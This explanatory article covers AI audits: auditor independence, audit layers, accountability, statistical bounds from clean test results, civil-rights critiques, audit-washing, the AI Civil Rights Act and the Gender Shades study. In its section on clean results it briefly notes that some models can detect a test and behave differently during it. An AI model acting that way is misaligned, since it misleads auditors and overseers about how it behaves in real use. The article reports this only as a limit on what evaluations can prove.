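# AI audits: which risks of deployed systems they can address, and what accountability they require

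## What an AI audit is and what its result can show

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reports the result. Accountants have long audited company books, and inspectors have long audited workplaces for safety, but auditing software is recent. *Auditing large language models* (2023), a proposal for checking the kind of system that powers chatbots, traces the field to a 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. Kun explains in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) that the 2014 paper adapted a method for detecting discrimination, in which pairs of testers who differ clearly in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach landlords, and researchers compare how each tester is treated. Today technology companies audit their own products, consultancies sell audits, journalists and academics carry them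 out uninvited, and a few laws require them.

In an invented example, a city puts a chatbot on its website to tell residents who qualifies for housing benefit, which papers to send and when the money comes. A software vendor built the chatbot on top of a general-purpose language model that it rents from a large AI company. The vendor is the chatbot's developer, and the city, which uses it on residents, is the deployer.

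### The parts of an audit

An audit has a target, criteria, evidence, an auditor, a report and a recipient. For the chatbot, the target might be the version that went live on 1 March, and the criterion might be at most one wrong answer per thousand eligibility questions. The evidence would be transcripts of test conversations that experienced benefits officers have marked. An auditing firm would compare the marks with the limit and report to the city council, which can cancel the vendor's contract.

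The formal vocabulary comes from management auditing. ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. A criterion can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the policy of the organisation being audited (the auditee). Each comparison of evidence with a criterion yields a finding, and the auditor draws a conclusion from all the findings together. Accountants use the term "assurance" for the degree of confidence an auditor states in a conclusion.

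*The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), requires a report to have at least one intended user other than the party responsible for the matter under examination. That user may be in the same organisation, as when a board of directors receives a report on the managers' work.

Audit criteria vary widely in precision. *Auditing large language models* separates compliance audits, which compare a target with a predefined standard, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. In a compliance audit of the chatbot, the auditor would check whether it stays within the one-in-a-thousand limit. In a risk audit, the auditor might discover that the chatbot gives sound answers to tenants but poor ones to people who live on houseboats, a problem nobody had set a limit for.

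Scholars differ slightly on what counts as an AI audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, requires only that an auditor evaluate a system against specific criteria and give the findings to the auditee, the public or another actor such as a regulator. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, set more conditions. The auditor must work separately from the team that engineered the system, though both may belong to the same company. The target must be a specific, named object, preferably one in real use, and the work must aim, openly or implicitly, at accountability. A paper that tests an abstract notion of fairness on a model its authors trained as an illustration does not meet these conditions, even if its statistics are good.

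### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

People often use "audit" interchangeably with "impact assessment", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance", as Bogen observes in *Assessing AI* (2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. Bogen sorts these exercises by how broad a question the examiner asks and how independent the examiner is of the organisation being examined.

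*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it, and "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can contain both. If the vendor puts 10,000 questions to the chatbot and publishes the share of right answers, it has run an evaluation. The same answers become audit evidence when someone outside the engineering team compares them with the agreed limit and reports the outcome to the council. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, can also supply evidence for an audit.

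An impact assessment examines how a system is likely to affect people, usually before launch. City officials might ask what would happen to a tenant if the chatbot wrongly discouraged them from applying, and whether people with poor English would suffer most. The assessment can end with a list of risks, without a pass or fail verdict. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treats audits and impact assessments as complements.

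A certificate is a certification body's statement that a target met a named standard, normally based on an audit. The holder can show it to buyers without disclosing the audit's findings. If the vendor holds a certificate for its quality-management procedures, the certificate tells the council that an auditor found those procedures in order, but not what the system's error rate on housing benefit is.

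### Who carries out the audit

In a first-party audit, the auditee examines itself. In a second-party audit, one of its contractors or customers examines it. In a third-party audit, an auditor independent of the auditee examines it.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* gives examples of first-, second- and third-party audits. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, which the press reported in 2018. Companies rarely disclose what their own auditors find. In a second-party audit, two academics worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested its code on deliberately biased data. Pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", and other researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that its employees were among the authors. HireVue, a competitor, commissioned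 an audit and was criticised for misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Critics of the industry call it "audit-washing" when someone uses a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. The best-known third-party audit is by the news organisation ProPublica, whose reporters analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

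Sources define these labels differently. ISO counts certification bodies and government regulators as third parties because they are independent organisations. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classifies auditors by their contractual relationship with the auditee, so a certifier hired by the auditee is a second party. Birhane and colleagues also classify auditors by contract, but use only two classes, internal and external. They therefore count the firms that large online platforms must hire under the European Union's Digital Services Act as "internal", although the Act calls them independent auditors. A reader cannot tell from the phrase "independent third-party audit" alone who chose the auditor and who paid.

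The choice of auditor affects what an audit of the benefits chatbot can show. The vendor's own staff can trace a wrong answer to the document or instruction that caused it. A firm hired by the city can check the vendor's promises against the contract, using whatever records the contract lets it see. A tenants' association needs no permission to pose as applicants and ask the questions its members care about. But it will probably have only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model, its data or company records.

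### Model, deployed system and organisation

*Auditing large language models* proposes audits at three layers: the organisation that develops a language model, the model itself before anyone adapts it to a particular use, and each application built on it. The table applies these layers to the chatbot, with the vendor and the city as the organisational layer.

| What the auditor examines | A question about the benefits chatbot | Typical evidence | What stays open |
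|---|---|---|---|
| The language model underneath | Does it invent facts, or leak personal data from its training text? | Benchmark scores, attempted attacks, review of training data | Whether it handles this city's benefit rules correctly |
| The deployed chatbot | Do residents get right answers in every language the city offers? | Test conversations, logs of real ones, interviews with residents | Whether anyone has the duty to fix the errors |
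| The vendor or the city | Who reads complaints, and who can switch the chatbot off? | Written procedures, staff interviews, incident records | How often the chatbot is wrong |

A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next. A model auditor might use TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions across 38 subject areas, but *Auditing large language models* warns that a strong score there does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain. Housing benefit is one such domain. A laboratory test of the finished chatbot also does not establish how people will use it. Groves points out that a system can appear free of discrimination in the laboratory and still produce discriminatory outcomes in a particular setting. For instance, city staff might start turning away callers whom the chatbot has already told not to apply. To detect this, an auditor has to look beyond the software,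 which Birhane and colleagues call an ecosystem audit. They cite a study of child-welfare algorithms whose researchers held workshops with front-line workers and affected families.

An audit before launch can prevent harm but cannot draw on evidence from real use. After launch, an auditor can examine the system once or monitor it continuously.

### Accountability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a widely used account from the study of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as damaging publicity. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information.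 Transparency alone is not accountability either, because a company can publish everything without any particular forum examining it.

Suppose an auditor finds that the chatbot wrongly tells one disabled tenant in fifty that they do not qualify, and the council summons the vendor. The audit improves the explanation by giving councillors firmer evidence than the vendor's own account. It also gives them a criterion and a measured shortfall to use in reaching a judgment. Whether the vendor then loses money or the chatbot goes offline depends on the contract, the law and the councillors' resolve, none of which the auditor controls. Bovens describes public audit offices as being in the same position, since they can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, and leave that to parliaments.

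Kun, who applies this scheme to AI, matches the stages of an audit to the steps of accountability. Gathering data corresponds to the request for an explanation and the response to it, analysing performance to discussion and judgment, and publicising the results to the sanction. The last match holds only where publicity harms the audited party. A vendor with a ten-year contract and no competitors may lose nothing from bad publicity, and Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Audits often seem to end without such consequences. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability outcomes their authors wanted, such as a product recall, a redesign or a change in policy.

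### What a clean result means

An auditor with finite time and money works from a sample, so an audit that finds nothing wrong can still have missed failures. Elementary probability shows how common those failures could be.

Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot fails on a randomly chosen use. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which all *n* tests would still pass 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives it for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect.

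With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, a step that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out for language models. If the city's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year, the clean audit is compatible with up to 60 failures a year. For a general-purpose model that passes the same number of tests and then serves a billion uses, the figure is up to 300,000. In both cases the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, an auditor would need three million clean tests.

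The bound also applies to average use, so the failure rate could be higher for some groups of users. If only 200 of the 10,000 test conversations were in Somali, the bound for Somali speakers is 3/200, or 1.5%, fifty times the overall bound.

How strongly a clean result supports a system's safety therefore depends on how rare the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a set of 520 test prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark, and compares two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the safer hypothesis, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Skilled attacks can provide stronger evidence than routine prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team of attackers would break a dangerous system nine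 times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. One unsuccessful attempt by such a team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts testing for a one-in-a-thousand failure.

This arithmetic assumes conditions that the auditor has to establish separately. The tests must be independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same fifty questions amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. The tests must also resemble real use. Benefits officers tend to write clear test questions, while a resident may type half a sentence about a landlord, a divorce and a lost letter. Kaur adds that passing must reflect a general property of the system and not a learned ability to pass. This is a concern because some models can now detect a test and behave differently during it.

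If the officers who mark the transcripts notice only half of the wrong answers, the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles to 0.06%. The result also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports results under three definitions, from a strict one that counts only harmful outputs to a broad one that includes gibberish. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its outputs, which count as failures under the broad definition but not the strict one. Bogen advises evaluators to fix the acceptable range before testing and to disclose which version of the system they examined.

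The version matters because the bound describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Developers update models, vendors rewrite instructions and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For the chatbot, one such assumption is that the benefit rules haven't changed. If the city raises the income limit in April and nobody updates the chatbot, answers that passed the March audit will be wrong.

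## The case for audits and the civil-rights objection

Supporters of AI audits generally accept that an audit can miss rare failures and that a clean result can go out of date. They compare audits with the developer's own account of its system, which is usually what a city council or a rejected job applicant would have otherwise. Civil-rights critics compare audits with other measures a legislature could take against a harmful system, such as banning a use or letting people sue, and some suspect that audits make those measures less likely.

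### Why supporters want audits

Outsiders can rarely see how an AI system reaches its results. A model trained on past data makes predictions from patterns that even its developers may struggle to describe, so publishing the code explains little. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper by Goodman and Tréhu, points out that an auditor doesn't need an explanation of the system to investigate whether it is accurate or treats groups differently. A rejected applicant is in a worse position than an auditor, because the applicant sees only one decision and discrimination usually becomes visible only across many.

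Companies also have an interest in finding their own products safe and fair. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) calls outside research essential so that AI companies do not evaluate their own products. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, reviewed AI accountability policy in 2023 and 2024. The union federation AFL-CIO argued to the agency that certificates generally establish only that a developer followed guidelines written by the developer or its industry. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) also records the opposing view of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which preferred voluntary codes and industry standards to regulation.

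An audit can also catch a fault before it hurts anyone. Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argue in *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing Is Key to Protecting Civil Rights* (2023), a column syndicated by Creators, that an audit before deployment helps an employer decide whether to adopt a hiring tool at all. This argument is strongest for common faults, which show up even in small samples. If a tool wrongly rejects 47% of qualified people in one group and 20% in another, a sample of a hundred qualified people from each will almost always show a gap.

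Finally, regulators need evidence before they can act. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which drew on more than 1,400 public comments, describes accountability as a chain in which developers and deployers supply information, independent evaluators use it to examine the system, and their findings contribute to consequences such as regulation, legal liability or lost customers. NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems, in some cases both before and after release, and that the government keep registries of these systems, incidents and audits. It held that auditors should at least be able to check a company's claims about performance, limitations and internal controls.

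One can accept all of this and still oppose a legal duty to audit, because the case for a legal duty also depends on a claim about incentives. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, told NTIA that companies will not examine themselves rigorously unless the result affects what they care about most. NTIA's commenters also disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on the criteria.

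By 2026 the idea had support well beyond government. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes efforts to have outsiders assess AI systems, including industry proposals, state laws, federal bills and executive action. Some would require audits of particular uses. Others would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that certify models against specific claims. Still others would create a government body to approve systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

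### The system and the institution that uses it

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry's power, made a broad case against relying on audits. It objected that auditors typically test a system's technical performance, often in laboratory-like conditions, and leave out the business model and power of the organisation using it. Human oversight does not make up for these omissions, because reviewers tend to defer to the system.

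Suppose the benefits chatbot answers every question correctly and the city then closes its telephone line. The city saves money, but residents who cannot type or read well lose access to the service. An auditor who only grades the chatbot's transcripts would find nothing wrong. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe how a system can cut an agency's costs while applicants take on more of the delay, the paperwork and the work of appealing. They want auditors to count these burdens as part of performance.

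Defenders of audits can answer this objection by broadening what audits cover. UK regulators have proposed "governance audits", which require a company to document who designs, manages and oversees its algorithms. The AI Now Institute itself sees more promise in these than in technical tests.

Facebook's civil-rights audit, which the German Marshall Fund paper examines, shows what a wider audit can achieve. Under pressure from Congress and civil-rights groups, the company commissioned it in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and Megan Cacace, a civil-rights lawyer. Their 89-page final report, published in 2020, judged the company's decisions as well as its software. It called the choice to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but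 not all of them. Rashad Robinson, president of the advocacy group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". Murphy later pointed to tangible results. Auditing the institution as well as its software answers the objection about scope, but nobody outside Facebook had the power to make it comply.

### Whether the system should exist

An auditor usually takes the system's purpose as given, and so doesn't ask whether the system would be just if it did its task perfectly. The AI Now Institute quotes this question from the researchers Gansky and McDonald.

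As an example of the problem, Ragnedda and Ruiu cite an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers calculated in 2019 that a closer measure of need would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it.

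But the people who exposed the fault were outside examiners. They compared the scores with how ill patients were, a criterion the developer had not used. Auditors can therefore challenge a system's objective when they have data on what that objective is supposed to represent. They can also advise against using a system. Gerchick and Akselrod consider abandoning a tool a proper outcome of an audit. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* is a bill before the U.S. Congress that many civil-rights groups support. It would require auditors working for a deployer to review whether the system is necessary and proportionate, and to describe the process it replaces.

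Measurement cannot settle some questions about purpose, such as whether a government should score families for the risk of child abuse. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not take such decisions away from legislators, courts or affected communities. They want auditors to report who chose the objective, which alternatives that person considered, who controls the data and the contract, and who can contest a decision. Such a report helps only if someone with the authority to refuse the system reads it before the system is in place.

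### Groups and harms without a metric

Auditors can compare error rates only for groups they can identify and harms they can count. Gerchick and Akselrod note that New York City's law on hiring tools requires figures by race and sex but not by disability, age or pregnancy. Disability is especially hard to cover with statistics, partly because employers often lack records of applicants' disabilities. Disabilities also differ. A speech-analysis tool may fail people who stammer while working well for people who use wheelchairs, so an average over all disabled applicants could hide the failure.

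The AI Now Institute adds that a numerical score can conceal the value judgments behind it, and that auditors who sort people into racial categories treat those categories as natural facts. Some harms may be too scattered for any standard audit template. For this reason, Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook as a whole.

The obvious reply is to measure more and to use evidence other than numbers. The ACLU's Creators column calls for results broken down by overlapping groups, and for teams of social scientists and lawyers who consult the people affected. The AI Civil Rights Act lists fifteen protected characteristics or clusters of them, including limited English, source of income and veteran status. If a developer lacks data on these characteristics, the audit must describe the alternative methods used.

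However, adding more categories soon leaves too few people in each group to analyze. Fifteen characteristics with two values each produce 32,768 combinations, far more than most employers have applicants. Interviews can uncover harm in a group too small for statistics, but they seldom yield a threshold that a company can clearly fail. AI Now makes this complaint about broad "socio-technical" audits, whose benchmarks it considers vague. Using both statistics and interviews reduces the risk that an audit leaves people out or lets a company argue its way to a pass, provided that the auditor reports which groups the statistics do not cover.

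### Why one score can be both fair and unfair

Even with good data on every group, someone has to choose the measure of fairness. The best-known dispute about that choice concerns COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica criticised it in 2016 for its higher rate of false positives among Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, defended it as about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a critique on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, treats the dispute as evidence that an auditor can find a system fair or unfair by choosing the metric.

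The arithmetic allows both sides to be right. Suppose a score that flags people as likely to reoffend is applied to two groups of 1,000. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 30% will. In both groups, the score has a precision of 60%, meaning that 60% of the people it flags do reoffend, and a miss rate of 30%, meaning that it fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
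|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Of these, missed | 150 | 90 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false flag as such a person in group B. A general formula gives the same result:

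FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group that will reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, FNR (false-negative rate) is the miss rate, and FPR (false-positive rate) is the percentage of people who will not reoffend that the score flags.

The formula follows from the number of correct flags. The score correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the people who will reoffend, so correct flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or two-thirds at a precision of 0.6. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of the people who will not reoffend. That share is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 47%, for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%, for group B.

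If *p*, the rate of the predicted outcome, differs between groups, an imperfect score that correctly flags anyone cannot have the same precision, miss rate and false-positive rate for each group. In the COMPAS data, the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. Better engineering could reduce the score's errors for everyone, but it could not make all three measures equal unless its predictions were perfect.

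A designer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 20%, but only by changing precision or the miss rate. If the miss rate stayed at 30%, precision in group A would have to rise to 78%. That would require a better predictor, and a flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. If precision stayed at 60%, the score would have to miss 70% of the people in group A who will reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about false positives, a judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, and a future victim would want few misses. Choosing among these interests is a value judgment, and an auditor who picks a measure without explaining why makes that judgment on everyone else's behalf.

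The formula also takes *p* as given. Researchers generally observe arrests or convictions, not every offence. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, some of the 50% reflects policing, and an auditor who relies on those records will count some of the resulting flags as correct. AI Now's warning about the conditions of data collection applies here.

Some choices of measure are still better than others. A legislature can choose a criterion openly, and an auditor can report several measures side by side. The AI Civil Rights Act instead prescribes no single statistic. If a system affects a protected group differently, the company would have to show that its practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Even then, the practice would be unlawful if an alternative could serve that purpose with a smaller difference. A court applying this test to the invented score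 would ask whether such an alternative exists, and it could not answer that from either the 60% precision or the 47% false-positive rate alone.

### Who does the work

The AI Now Institute argues that audits place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources, such as academic researchers and the communities that a system harms. Laws that give researchers access to company data work only if enough researchers have the time, money and skill to use it. Companies can also obstruct research. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. Asking affected people to take part in audits can add to their burden if nobody pays them or acts on what they report.

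Governments can shift some of this burden. NTIA recommended public money for test datasets, computing power and training, and its *Ecosystem Requirements* describes a supply of qualified auditors as essential to rigorous evaluation. The Stanford brief proposes safe harbours, which would legally protect outsiders who test systems in good faith. AI Now supports such protections and wants communities to have resources to document harms, but does not want either to replace duties on companies.

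A law can also make the company pay for the audit, but this again raises the problem of independence. The AI Civil Rights Act would bar auditors who helped build the system, work for the company in another role or hold a financial interest in the company. It would still let the company choose and pay the auditor, and an auditing firm that wants repeat business has some reason to go easy on its client.

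Without any audit, the burden can fall on the injured person. *AI Civil Rights Act*, a campaign page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a US legal organisation, argues that people often do not know that an algorithm has harmed them until it is too late. A tenant rejected by a screening tool may never learn that the tool existed, let alone obtain the thousands of other decisions needed to prove a pattern. AI Now's objection is therefore strong against unfunded audits by volunteers but weaker against audits that companies must fund and regulators must read.

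### Audit-washing

An inadequate audit can be worse than none if people stop asking questions because of it. The German Marshall Fund paper describes how this happened with privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, often settles cases on condition that the company hires an outside assessor. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts ruled against the company in several cases, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessor had checked Google's conduct against the company's own goals, so Google could get a good result even if it was breaking the law.

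*Fairness Audits as Theater* describes how a clean report can protect a company. Its lawyers can present the report as evidence of care, and its staff can believe the matter is closed. Officials may decide they don't need to investigate, which leaves affected people with less chance of a hearing than before. The Google case documents a misleading assessment, but it does not show how often such reports lead officials to drop an inquiry, which matters for judging whether audits do more harm than good.

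AI Now extends the argument from single companies to legislation. It contends that technology firms accept audits because a procedure is easier to absorb as a business cost than a prohibition, and that legislators who adopt audits then neglect stronger rules. A federal bill of June 2026 shows how audits could be traded for weaker regulation. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected. Legislators can also combine audits with stronger rights, so this trade is a political choice rather than a consequence of auditing.

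Goodman and Tréhu respond to audit-washing with stricter audits. They want every audit regime to specify who conducts the audit, what it examines, its purpose and the standard it applies. The AI Civil Rights Act would add legal safeguards by requiring companies to publish a notice that the audit "does not guarantee that this algorithm is safe" and by banning misleading advertising. The bill also doesn't list a clean audit among the exceptions to its ban on discrimination, so a company that passed an audit could still lose in court.

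### Better audits or other rules

Civil-rights advocates and their allies disagree about how central audits should be. The ACLU wants independent auditors to examine tools before and after deployment, use data from real use, and publish their results. It also tells employers to avoid some tools, including personality tests and AI-analysed interviews, because of the high risk of discrimination. It treats audits as a safeguard for tools that an employer still has reason to consider.

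The Center for Democracy & Technology also wants to make outside assessment work. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns that vague terms let companies tick boxes without addressing real risks. Because internal reviewers may see more but outsiders may be more credible, she recommends a mix of methods with clear goals and specific metrics. In September 2026 she and two colleagues wrote that a poorly designed system of third-party assessment could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. To succeed, then, the system must cover the main risks and the harms people actually suffer, without shielding companies from responsibility.

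The AI Now Institute wants regulation that does not centre on audits. It favours bright-line rules, which prohibit conduct outright, and attention to market power and business models. It still approves of inspections of algorithms by regulators, which it contrasts with general-purpose audits. One example is the Australian competition authority's examination of the ranking algorithm behind Trivago, a hotel-booking site. The authority asked only whether the company had broken a defined legal standard, and could take its findings to court.

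The Trivago inspection was itself an audit by the definition used here, since it applied a legal criterion and its findings went to a recipient that could impose consequences. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether rules must come before audits. AI Now wants legislators to decide which conduct is unlawful before inspectors look for it. The Center for Democracy & Technology is more willing to develop assessment methods while the rules are still being written. AI Now's order is safer when a harm is already familiar, as with racial discrimination in hiring. It offers less guidance on harms that nobody has yet described, and open-ended examination may be the only way to find those.

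### What civil-rights groups want in law

The main US civil-rights organisations support audits as part of a larger set of protections. When Senator Edward Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act on 2 December 2025, the heads of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, joined them at the press conference. The Lawyers' Committee (2025) praised the bill for combining a ban on discriminatory tools, independent audits and legal protection for people harmed. The ACLU of Oregon reports that the ACLU also urges Congress to pass the bill.

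The bill covers algorithms that influence important decisions about work, housing, credit, health care, policing, public benefits and several other areas. Before release, a company must consider whether harm is plausible and hire an outside auditor if it decides that it is. If it decides otherwise, it only has to send its reasons to the FTC. After release, the deployer checks each year for harm and must bring in an auditor if it finds any. Full evaluations go to the FTC within 30 days, and the company publishes a summary. Both before and after release, the company makes the first judgment about its own system, so a careless or self-serving answer can prevent the independent audit unless the FTC challenges it.

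Companies would also have to consult the communities that a system will affect, though those communities could not veto it. Companies would have to take reasonable steps against any harm the auditor identifies and certify that the benefits to affected people probably outweigh the harms. The FTC would write rules on when people may opt for a human decision or appeal to a human. The bill prohibits discriminatory uses and knowingly using an algorithm for important decisions when no evaluation has covered that use, but it does not ban whole categories of technology.

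It includes penalties, which Facebook's civil-rights audit lacked. Individuals could sue, alone or as a class, even if they had earlier agreed to use private arbitration. They could seek the greater of three times their damages or $15,000 per violation. State attorneys general could seek the greater of $15,000 per violation or 4% of a company's average annual revenue.

The bill has some gaps when applied to the benefits chatbot. The vendor would count as a developer, because the bill includes systems built for governments. The city probably would not count as a deployer, because the bill limits that term to those who use an algorithm commercially. Only a deployer's auditor has to consider necessity, so the bill might not require anyone to ask whether the city needed the chatbot. The bill's definition of harm also centres on protected characteristics, force and constitutional rights, so if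 the chatbot misled residents at random, the errors might not trigger an audit. A separate clause does require reasonable performance.

The 2024 version of the bill never left committee (GovExec, 2025). The new version was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*. That July, Markey had announced a wider set of AI bills covering biased algorithms, chatbots, data centres and workplace surveillance (Stan, 2026, *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*). Much of the regulation has meanwhile come from the states, and advocates fear that new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory systems (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

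## Face recognition: audits by outsiders

An outsider can audit a commercial product without a legal mandate or the company's consent. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three products that analyse faces, and all three companies released better versions within months of hearing the results. But police have continued to arrest innocent people after false face matches, which makes the case relevant to the civil-rights objection that technical audits leave out the institution that uses a system.

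### The 2018 audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined gender classification, in which software labels a face as male or female, rather than face recognition, in which it judges whose face it is. Existing test sets were a poor basis for comparing groups. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

The two researchers built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin-cancer risk. The researchers then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because anyone judging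 skin type from a photo can easily be off by one. They inferred sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. They judged each product by whether it worked equally well for each group, and set no pass mark. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

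| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A vendor could have used the last column alone to advertise accuracy of 88% to 94%. Results by skin type alone would also have been misleading, because Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. Darker women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors.

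The set includes about 270 darker women, so gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft's system made no errors on about 385 lighter men, but by the rule of three, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 0.8%.

Photo quality could also have explained the pattern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good portraits of both lighter and darker members. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's product made there was on a darker woman. Skin colour may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors.

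Gebru worked for the company that made one of the products, which would count against the audit under a strict test of independence. But the paper gives enough detail for others to rebuild the test set and repeat the audit.

### What publicity changed

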